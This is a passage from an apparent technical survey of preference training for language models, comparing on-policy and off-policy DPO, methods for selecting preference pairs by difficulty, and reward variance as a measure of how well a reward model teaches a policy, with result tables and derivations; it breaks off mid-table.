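The results also held for general preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on fresher samples scored higher on a separate reward model used as a proxy for human judgement. DPO improved both this model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model more than SFT on the chosen answers did.

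The two ingredients also worked well together. In on-policy DPO, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on pairs in which the higher-ranked answer is the chosen one. On the two tasks that rewarded short answers, on-policy DPO beat both PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and offline DPO. When the best answers were already common, all the methods performed about equally.

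Tajwar and colleagues explain the advantage through the direction of the KL divergence. SFT on good answers reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which is large if the policy misses any answer that the best policy would give. On-policy reinforcement learning instead reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is large if the policy gives answers that the best policy would avoid. The policy can reduce this second divergence quickly by concentrating on a few good answers. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer has a similar effect because most of the freed probability goes to the answers that were already most likely, but this helps only if those answers are good.

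In these experiments, on-policy sampling helped most when the best answers were rare. This seems to contradict the worry about weak policies, but length is an easy target to approach gradually. Some of a policy's answers are always shorter than others, so every batch can teach it to write still shorter ones. A policy that never completes a proof gets no such signal from a judge that only checks whether the proof is correct.

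### Three policies and two rounds

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared on-policy and off-policy pairs across policies of different ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had gone through SFT and RLHF, and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model through SFT only. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no fine-tuning, so they first gave it one pass of SFT on the dataset used for Zephyr.

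The off-policy pairs were other models' answers from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current policy answered each of the same prompts twice. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds. Each policy went through two rounds of DPO in every possible order, and the second round used the first round's result as its starting point and reference model. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the change from that round in brackets.

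| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| On-policy | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
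| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

Llama gained more from its own answers in every comparison, which agrees with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results for the same model. Phi-2 always did better with off-policy pairs, though its scores are so low and close together that chance may account for some of the differences. Zephyr at first gained more than twice as much from off-policy pairs as from its own answers, but after one round of off-policy pairs it gained four times as much from its own. It did much better when off-policy pairs came first, reaching 33.28 percent, compared with 19.16 percent after two on-policy rounds.

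Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy can't yet produce good answers and needs diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already produce good answers and benefits more from high-quality pairs.

To check whether diversity and quality matter in themselves, they built a third set of pairs for Zephyr, each made of two answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but as in on-policy pairs, one model wrote both answers. In the first round, the Llama pairs added 5.41 points, about as much as Zephyr's own pairs, even though GPT-4-turbo preferred Llama's answers to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59 percent of the time. After an off-policy round, the Llama pairs added 8.55 points, while more UltraFeedback pairs added 3.00.

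Good answers alone were evidently not enough in the first round, but a wider quality gap between the answers in each pair could explain that result as well as greater diversity could. Sun and colleagues measured diversity by the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Two answers from one model are usually similar in quality as well as wording, while UltraFeedback pairs combine answers from models of very different ability.

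The second round provides some evidence that on-policy pairs help for reasons other than answer quality. Zephyr gained 12.51 points from its own answers and 8.55 from Llama's. Its win rate before that round was slightly below Llama's, so its answers were probably no better than Llama's.

### Does the boundary test measure competence?

Sun and colleagues also offer a test for choosing between the two kinds of pairs. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two answers from the policy with each of two from the off-policy dataset. If the policy wins most of the comparisons, they recommend on-policy pairs. Running the test on 2,000 prompts takes about 3 percent of the compute needed for one pass of DPO on the full dataset.

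At the start, Llama's answers won 62 percent of their comparisons with the dataset's answers, Zephyr's won 40 percent and Phi-2's won 23 percent. (The paper's formula for this score gives the dataset's share, but its interpretation of the results fits only the policy's share.) After an off-policy round raised Zephyr's share to 66 percent, Zephyr gained more from its own answers, as the higher share predicted.

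Adding Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B brought the number of starting points for DPO to 15, and the test identified the better kind of pair for 14 of them. In four of those 14, though, the two kinds led to win rates less than a percentage point apart. The test was wrong about Zephyr after an on-policy round. Zephyr won 58 percent of the test's comparisons but gained more from off-policy pairs. It won only 46 percent when Sun and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to compare its answers with the dataset's chosen ones. The test failed more badly with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. It favored on-policy pairs for Llama after an off-policy round, but training on them cut Llama's win rate from 28.88 to 12.66 percent.

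The test measures a kind of competence, which is how good the policy's answers are compared with those in a particular dataset, according to a particular judge. But the original three models differ in size and earlier training as well as ability, so Llama might have preferred its own answers because it had already been through RLHF.

Zephyr, Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia all had SFT on the same dataset followed by the same off-policy round, but only Zephyr then gained more from its own answers. Its win rate after the off-policy round was 20.77 percent, while the others were between 1.28 and 7.24 percent. This suggests that ability matters beyond the number of training stages. Pythia is about the same size as Zephyr, so size can't fully explain the difference, but the models' pretraining also differed. A cleaner experiment would bring two copies of one model to the same win rate, one by SFT and the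 other by preference training, then compare what each learns from its own pairs.

### Coverage of good answers

One round of training on other models' answers may have made Zephyr's own answers more useful by improving their coverage. A source of answers covers the best policy well if it often produces the answers that the best policy would give. A simple measure is the largest value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ over all answers $y$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi$ is the source. If the best policy gives some answer half the time and the source gives it once in 200 attempts, the ratio for that answer is 100.

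Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use a milder measure, $C$, which compares how widely the two policies' answers vary in their features. They show that a method using only pairs from the initial policy needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's parameters. On-policy DPO in rounds needs only on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is a million labels versus about 460, ignoring constants. On-policy DPO needs fewer labels because each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch covers good answers better.

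Progress is this fast only if every batch exceeds a threshold that depends on coverage. The general bound on $C$ grows as $e^{2R}$, where $R$ limits the distance between the initial and best policies. The bound is about 7 at $R=1$ and about 22,000 at $R=5$, so a weak policy may need a very large first batch before it can learn much from its own answers. Choosing the pairs by an experimental design computed before training removes this dependence on coverage, and two rounds are then enough. But the design needs a suitable set of answers to choose from, which the weak policy may be unable to write.

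The proof assumes that the policy is linear in known features and that fresh labels follow the true preferences exactly. In practice, a reward model or an AI judge usually provides the new labels, so later rounds can repeat its mistakes. In experiments on language models by Kim, Yun and colleagues, on-policy DPO did better than off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round, which agrees with the general prediction.

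### How repeated rounds change the pairs

As the policy improves, the pairs it writes change. Suppose it solves a problem 1 percent of the time, and a correct answer's reward is one unit higher than a wrong one's. With $\beta = 0.25$, each perfectly optimised round of DPO multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 55.

| | Correct answers | Pairs with one correct and one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
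| Before training | 1% | 2% |
| After one round | 36% | 46% |
| After two rounds | 97% | 6% |

The first round provides the least to learn from, so a real policy might never reach the second row. Pairs from other models are most useful in this round. After two rounds, nearly all pairs contain two correct answers, so the judge has to find finer differences. Training on such similar answers can also cause likelihood displacement.

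If each round's result becomes the next reference model, repeated rounds also let the policy move further from where it started, even if the pairs never change. In theory, $t$ rounds with a given $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/t$, because each round multiplies the policy by the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$. A fair test of fresh answers therefore has to compare them with the same number of rounds on old answers.

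Kim, Bai and colleagues made this comparison with Tülu-3-8B-SFT. In each round the policy wrote 16 answers to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model scored these along with the original chosen answer, and the highest-scoring answer became the new chosen answer. The models trained on the new pairs beat those trained on the original pairs in 52.4 percent of comparisons after one round and 54.1 percent after two. The advantage is small, and the same reward model both selected the training answers and decided the comparisons.

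Two rounds of training on improved pairs also beat a single DPO run on the original data in 58.6 percent of comparisons, but scores on other tests mostly fell.

| Training | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 64.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| One round on improved pairs | 62.9 | 55.2 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| Two rounds on improved pairs | 61.6 | 57.1 | 77.0 | 68.6 |

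Kim, Bai and colleagues see no consistent sign that the policy exploited flaws in the reward model, but the loss of 7.5 points on IFEval is large and appeared only in the second round. A policy's answers can improve by the reward model's standard while the policy gets worse at following precise instructions.

### Mixing the policy's answers with others

Training on fresh samples from the policy mainly changes how often it gives answers it can already produce. *Large Language Model Post-Training (2026)*, a survey, describes online preference methods as reshaping a policy's behaviour more than broadening it. Mixing in answers from other sources could supply answers the policy can't write, but this has its own risks.

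In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the video platform Bilibili trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model to refuse unsafe requests. They first used human-written refusals as the chosen answers and the model's own replies as the rejected ones. The model then refused too often and forgot other skills. They got better results when they used a system prompt to make the model write the refusals itself. Li and colleagues attribute the first result to the human refusals' low probability under the model, and unlikely tokens do produce larger gradients. The model could also have learned to tell human writing from its own, since humans wrote all the chosen answers. Using the system prompt avoided both problems and still produced better answers than the model would have written without it, but this only works for skills the model already has.

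*CroCo* (2026) also found an advantage for the policy's own answers in multilingual training. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own pairs. With pairs from the smaller aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper concludes that the benefit depends on whether the policy wrote the answers, not on how good they are. But the only outside source was a smaller model, so answer quality could still explain the difference.

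*AIR* (2025) compared mixtures more directly. For each prompt, it collected four answers from the policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and four from other models, then trained the policy on four pairs. Every mixture had the same distribution of quality gaps, so a wider gap can't explain the differences. Pairing one of the policy's answers with each outside answer gave the best results, 1.38 points above purely off-policy pairs and 2.56 above purely on-policy ones. Outside answers were more useful than the policy's own for this model, which had gone through SFT but no preference training, much as they were for Zephyr in the first round.

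In an experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, training a model on pairs that combined its own answer with a fresh one from GPT-4-turbo made the model worse. But GPT-4-turbo wrote every chosen answer in that experiment, so authorship alone was enough to predict the label.

A developer can also mix whole on-policy and off-policy pairs. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) draws from the two sources with equal probability and reports that the combination improves alignment. A small share of on-policy answers may be enough to help, as it was in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

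## Can a comparison be too hard for the model being trained?

A correct label may still not help the model being trained. If a small model can't follow either of two proofs, a label saying that one is better may teach it about length or layout rather than proof. Some researchers have looked for such pairs by checking whether the model learns to rank the two answers correctly. Others have removed the pairs and checked whether the model improves.

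### Why a wrong order survives training

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four models scored 40 to 42 percent, worse than guessing. Length partly explains these low scores, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability and chosen answers tend to be longer. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the same four models' scores to 53 or 54 percent.

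Ranking accuracy uses the policy's own probabilities, whereas the DPO loss depends on how far they have moved from the reference model's. Let

$$c = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)},$$

which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The chosen answer's lead in implicit reward is then

$$u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + c\right].$$

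The policy ranks the pair correctly once the logarithm inside the brackets reaches zero, which means $u \ge \beta c$. Since the loss $-\log\sigma(u)$ falls as $u$ rises, the order is right exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

Suppose the reference model gives the blunt email reply a log-probability of −150 and the polite one −190, so $c = 40$. Length alone could produce this gap if the polite reply had 40 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1. The table shows this pair during training at $\beta = 0.1$.

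| Polite reply's lead in implicit reward | Loss | DPO weight | Blunt reply's remaining advantage in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0 |

By the third row the loss has fallen by 82 percent, but the blunt reply is still about 485 million times as likely as the polite one. The weight on the pair has also dropped to a quarter of its starting value, so further progress is slow. A smaller $\beta$ makes the order easier to reverse. At $\beta = 0.01$, the polite reply becomes more likely than the blunt one when the loss reaches 0.51.

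It isn't obvious that DPO should reverse this pair. If labellers prefer the polite reply with probability $p$, the optimal lead is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a lead of four requires 98 percent of them to agree. If fewer agree, even a perfectly trained policy would rank the pair wrongly.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues then trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the run they describe in most detail, which used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss also fell on the pairs whose order stayed wrong, as the formula predicts.

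The policy can learn something from a pair even if training doesn't correct how it ranks the two answers. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The policy may never write either answer in a pair, in which case their order matters less than how the update changes the answers it does write.

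### Measuring difficulty by validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's difficulty by what a model can learn about it from other pairs. They split a dataset in half, train a copy of the policy with DPO on each half, and compute each copy's DPO loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this for three random splits, training six models in total, and average each pair's three losses. A loss above 0.69 means training on the other pairs has moved the model towards the rejected answer.

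Across 40 runs, four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 held-out pairs in much the same order. Validation loss correlated at about 0.93 with the training step at which a model learned a pair.

Gao and colleagues next trained four SFT models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs sorted from easy to hard. Performance dropped when training reached the hardest pairs. On UltraFeedback, these pairs lowered win rate by 9.4 percent overall. Training on only the easier pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

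Pan and colleagues' results suggest that easy pairs may have better chosen answers, but this alternative explanation is unlikely to be the main one. The scores that GPT-4 and a reward model gave the chosen answers overlapped heavily between easy, medium and difficult pairs.

### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

A wrong label would also produce a high validation loss. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs in Argilla-7k, a small dataset with a reputation for quality. Performance dropped as before, and they concluded that label errors were not the primary cause. This test is weaker than it looks, because reversing the labels improves them only if more than half were wrong to begin with. If 30 percent were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70 percent wrong.

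A better test was to reverse only the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model. DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1 to 15.4 percent for Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.1 percent for Llama-3-8B. Label errors that ArmoRM can detect therefore explain little of the harm.

Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that difficulty has more than one cause. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels are correct, but the tasks include adding a 15-digit number and translating Japanese into Filipino, which may well be beyond a 7-billion-parameter model. Among the hardest pairs, the researchers think some labels are wrong. The rejected answer is childish, giggling chatter in all three of the easiest pairs, but in one of the three hardest, similar chatter is chosen over a plain "Yes." A model that has learned from the other pairs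 to avoid such chatter will get this pair wrong however capable it is. Validation loss therefore measures disagreement with the rest of the dataset as well as a lack of ability.

The best evidence that ability matters comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, from easy to hard. They fitted a parabola to the win rates from ten runs per size, and it peaked at 64 percent of the data for the 3B model, 71 percent for the 7B model and 81 percent for the 14B model. Wrong labels alone would not obviously produce this pattern, since a wrong label is still wrong for a larger model. But the result covers only one model family and one dataset of 7,000 pairs, with ArmoRM as the only judge.

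### Training on the easier half

Gao and colleagues used these findings to build Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in order of difficulty. The table shows win rates, and those on AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

| Training | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% | 1.3% | 6.2% | 3.3% |
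| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 10.4% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 17.0% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

These gains are large, though the DPO figures come from another team's runs. But Mistral-7B scored only 14.5 on GSM8K, a mathematics test, after Selective DPO, compared with 30.4 after ordinary DPO. When Gao and colleagues kept 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50, the score rose to 28.6. They attribute the drop partly to losing mathematical pairs, which tend to be difficult, and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Pairs that seem too hard when the test is general conversation may still be needed for another skill.

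### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They take a Llama 3 model that has already been through preference training, use its SFT checkpoint as the reference model, and compute the chosen answer's lead over the rejected answer in implicit reward for every pair. They then train a different model on the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest leads.

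Qi and colleagues argue that a lead near zero produces a larger gradient than a large positive lead and leaves more uncertainty about the label. But their rule uses the signed lead, so it first selects pairs with the most negative leads, where the aligned model favours the rejected answer. The DPO loss rises as the lead falls, so if the same models computed both measures, Qi and colleagues would keep the pairs that Gao and colleagues discard first.

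They tested the rule by training Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on four datasets. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 2.6 percent before DPO.

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

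The hardest tenth of the pairs matched or beat the full dataset, but a random tenth nearly matched it. Choosing hard pairs added only 0.9 to 1.3 points over choosing at random.

The same selection had mixed results when used to train reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Training on the hardest tenth of Skywork gave 75.9 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.9 percent for a random tenth and 78.1 percent for the full dataset. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the hardest tenth gave 61.4 percent, the random tenth 63.4 percent and the full dataset 83.5 percent.

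Accuracy fell from 70.6 percent for a reward model trained on the hardest 10 percent of SHP to 62.8 percent for one trained on the hardest 5 percent. The hardest pairs probably include many bad labels, which would explain the drop. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because 5 percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,100 random pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 70.2 percent.

### Do the two results conflict?

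| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | DPO loss on unseen pairs | Signed lead in implicit reward |
| Models that compute it | Copies of the policy, trained on half of the same dataset | An outside model that already had preference training |
| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% | Hardest 10% |
| Policies trained with DPO | Four SFT models, 7B to 9B | Tülu-3-8B-SFT |
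| Datasets | UltraFeedback, Argilla-7k | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback, RLHFlow |

The two rules are opposites, but they may count different pairs as hard. Gao and colleagues call a pair hard if it contradicts the other half of its own dataset, while Qi and colleagues call it hard if a model trained elsewhere prefers the other response or has no clear preference. In a dataset that mostly rewards long answers, a pair that correctly rewards a short one could have a high validation loss but be easy for an outside model trained on better data.

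Some evidence counts against this reconciliation. When Qi and colleagues computed the leads with a Gemma or Tülu model instead, reward-model accuracy on Skywork changed by only about one point, which suggests that difficulty depends little on the model that measures it. If so, the results on UltraFeedback do conflict, because training on the hardest tenth should have gone badly but didn't. Neither team reports how much the two selections overlap. Computing both measures on UltraFeedback and training one policy on each selection would settle the question.

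Qi and colleagues compared their method with a baseline they attribute to Gao and colleagues, which did worse on all four datasets. The comparison isn't decisive, because Qi and colleagues limited the baseline to 10 percent of the data, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs also hurts. Qi and colleagues also describe the baseline as choosing pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues selected pairs by validation loss.

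### Undecided pairs and contradicted pairs

A small lead can mean that the model is undecided or that it firmly disagrees with the label. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, separate these cases with a score they call alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |d| - |u|.$$

Here $d$ is the chosen answer's lead in the scores of an outside reward model, and $u$ is its lead in implicit reward, as before. The score is high when the reward model scores the two answers very differently but the policy's implicit rewards for them are close. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 units above the right one, while the policy's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the right one. The pair's score is 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3. Without the absolute values it would be 11.7, about seven times the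 average for that version, and the mislabelled pair would look extremely valuable. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often for pairs selected using the absolute values than for pairs selected by the signed version.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the pairs but reduces the weight of those the implicit reward ranks wrongly. It multiplies DPO's loss by $p^{\gamma}$, where $p = \sigma(u)$ is the predicted probability of the label and $\gamma = 0.05$. The paper describes this as focusing on pairs the model already ranks correctly, but moderately misranked pairs still get the highest weight. Differentiating the loss gives a weight of 0.47 at $p = 0.5$ (0.50 in DPO), 0.71 at $p = 0.1$ (0.90 in DPO) and 0.46 at $p = 0.001$ (0.999 in DPO), so only the most severely misranked pairs lose much weight. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from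 48.2 percent with DPO to 54.7 percent with FocalPO. Emphasising misranked pairs instead gave worse results than DPO.

Reducing the weight of contradicted pairs protects against wrong labels with little downside. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a method of this kind in simulations. The method cut the error in the estimated preference from 0.632 to 0.381 when some labels were randomly flipped, and raised it only from 0.162 to 0.178 when the labels were clean. The simulations can't show how much a language model loses when the contradicted label is correct and concerns something the model has yet to learn.

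### Selection on other models and sizes

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the selection of preference pairs on models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. They estimated a pair's influence by how closely its gradient agrees with the average gradient on a validation set. Training on low-influence pairs raised the loss on test pairs, and training on high-influence pairs led to overfitting. Pairs with intermediate influence worked best.

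Computing influence exactly for 5,000 pairs took ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, so the paper uses two faster substitutes. One is the preferred response's lead over the rejected one in implicit reward after a short round of training. The other is how much lower the pair's loss is under a copy of the model trained on the validation set. The paper keeps pairs in the middle range of both measures, which removes some of the easiest pairs as well as the hardest. The table shows how often each DPO-trained model beat its own SFT version on UltraFeedback prompts.

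| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Middle range | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 75.3% | 76.0% | 86.1% | 56% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.9% | 67.4% | 78.5% | 52% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 70.5% | 68.3% | 79.6% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 74.8% | 84.0% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 64% |

Selection added 9 to 13 points for the Pythia models and about 6 for the two larger ones. This fits the finding that larger models can handle more of the data, although the larger models also come from different families than Pythia. Zhang and colleagues also found that the pairs kept for models from the same family overlapped more than those kept for models from different families. Gao and colleagues had found a similar effect earlier, when a 7B model trained on an order computed with 3B models improved slightly less than it did with its own order.

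Selective DPO did much less well when Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran it. Their paper, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, compares it with DPO and with their own method, MixDPO, on four models of similar size. In MixDPO, a pair counts as difficult if the ratings of its two answers are almost equal. The method applies DPO to the other pairs first, then SFT to the chosen answers of the difficult ones. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

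| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 5.1% | 2.4% | 19.5% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 7.7% | 3.5% | 29.5% |

Selective DPO beat DPO on only one of the four models Pang and colleagues tested, and it collapsed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They were testing a rival method and note that such methods are sensitive to their settings, so the collapse may come from the tuning. The results still show that the large gains don't transfer reliably.

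MixDPO's results suggest that a pair can be too close for DPO and still contain an answer worth imitating. Imitating answers with SFT worked only for the closest pairs. When Pang and colleagues applied SFT to about half of the data instead of a tenth, Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 14.4 to 3.8 percent. MixDPO also scored lower than DPO with Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard (16.6 against 20.4).

How prompts and pairs are selected may matter less when the policy writes the answers itself. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that choosing prompts by the policy's uncertainty and pairs by the difference in reward did little or no better than choosing at random. The paper attributes this partly to the variety of answers the policy already supplies.

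## What makes a reward model a good teacher for a particular policy?

In reward-model RLHF, only the reward model trains on the comparisons, so a pair that would confuse the policy can still be useful. But a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still teach a policy almost nothing. The policy learns mainly from differences in reward between answers it is likely to write, and those differences can be tiny even when the ranking is correct.

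### How scores move a policy

PPO and similar algorithms raise a policy's average reward by following the policy gradient, which is the gradient of that average with respect to the policy's parameters. Suppose once more that a policy has a separate, freely adjustable logit $\theta_y$ for each possible answer $y$. Its average reward is $\bar r = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. Raising the logit of $y$ raises that answer's own probability at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers the probability of every other answer $y'$ at the rate $\pi(y)\pi(y')$. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

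$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,r(y')\Big] = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

Each answer's logit moves by the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward. The KL penalty doesn't affect the first step, because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference model.

As in on-policy DPO, a very rare answer hardly moves, even if its reward is high. The likely answers hardly move either if the reward model gives them all about the same score, since each score is then close to the average. The squared length of the gradient obeys

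$$\lVert \nabla \bar r \rVert^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2,$$

and the right-hand side is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. As this variance approaches zero, the policy gradient vanishes.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, build a theory on this quantity, which they call reward variance. It equals half the mean squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy:

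$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

If a right answer scores one, a wrong answer scores zero, and the policy answers correctly with probability $s$, the variance of the score is $s(1-s)$. This is half the chance that two independently sampled answers include one right and one wrong.

Razin and colleagues' first theorem covers ordinary language models that write one token at a time. The time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, where the variance is an average over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 thus makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores. They prove it by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well as the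 gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

A small example shows how the policy's ability affects how well a reward model teaches it. The three possible replies to the professor are blunt, polite and excellent, with true qualities of 2, 6 and 9. A reward model scores them 0, 0.9 and 1.0, so it ranks them perfectly. The values in the last two rows of the table are per unit of step size.

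| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of blunt, polite, excellent | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.50, 0.49 |
| Average score | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Reward variance | 0.212 | 0.011 |
| First change in the three logits | −0.230, +0.176, +0.054 | −0.009, −0.020, +0.029 |
| First gain in average quality | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The weak policy improves about 11 times as fast as the strong one. The strong policy could still improve, because half its replies are merely polite, but the reward model scores those almost the same as the excellent ones.

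A different reward model scores the three replies 0.1, 0 and 1.0. It scores the blunt reply above the polite one, so it gets one of the three possible comparisons wrong. With this reward model, the strong policy's first gain rises from 0.04 to 0.37, because the two replies that policy usually writes now get very different scores. The weak policy's first gain falls from 0.41 to 0.03.

Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both effects for policies with one logit per answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it can be fast. The accurate model ranks the answers correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly equal scores. The inaccurate model scores one excellent answer far above the rest and ranks most of the others wrongly. Improvement with the inaccurate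 model is guaranteed to be fast only if the policy already writes the excellent answer fairly often. They also construct two reward models and two groups of starting policies with the same average quality. One group improves quickly with the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly with the second, and the other group does the reverse.

These results depend on the size of the score differences. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

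Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten multiplies their variance by 100, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Some algorithms rescale the scores during training. GRPO, for example, subtracts the average score of the answers sampled for a prompt and divides by the scores' standard deviation. This enlarges small differences between scores, but it also enlarges the reward model's errors.

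### Testing the theory

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and used them to relabel UltraFeedback. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs written by the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. For a sixth reward model, they squeezed the true reward's scores closer together but kept them in the same order. The table shows three of the trained models, the squeezed version and the true reward itself.

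| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on on-policy pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
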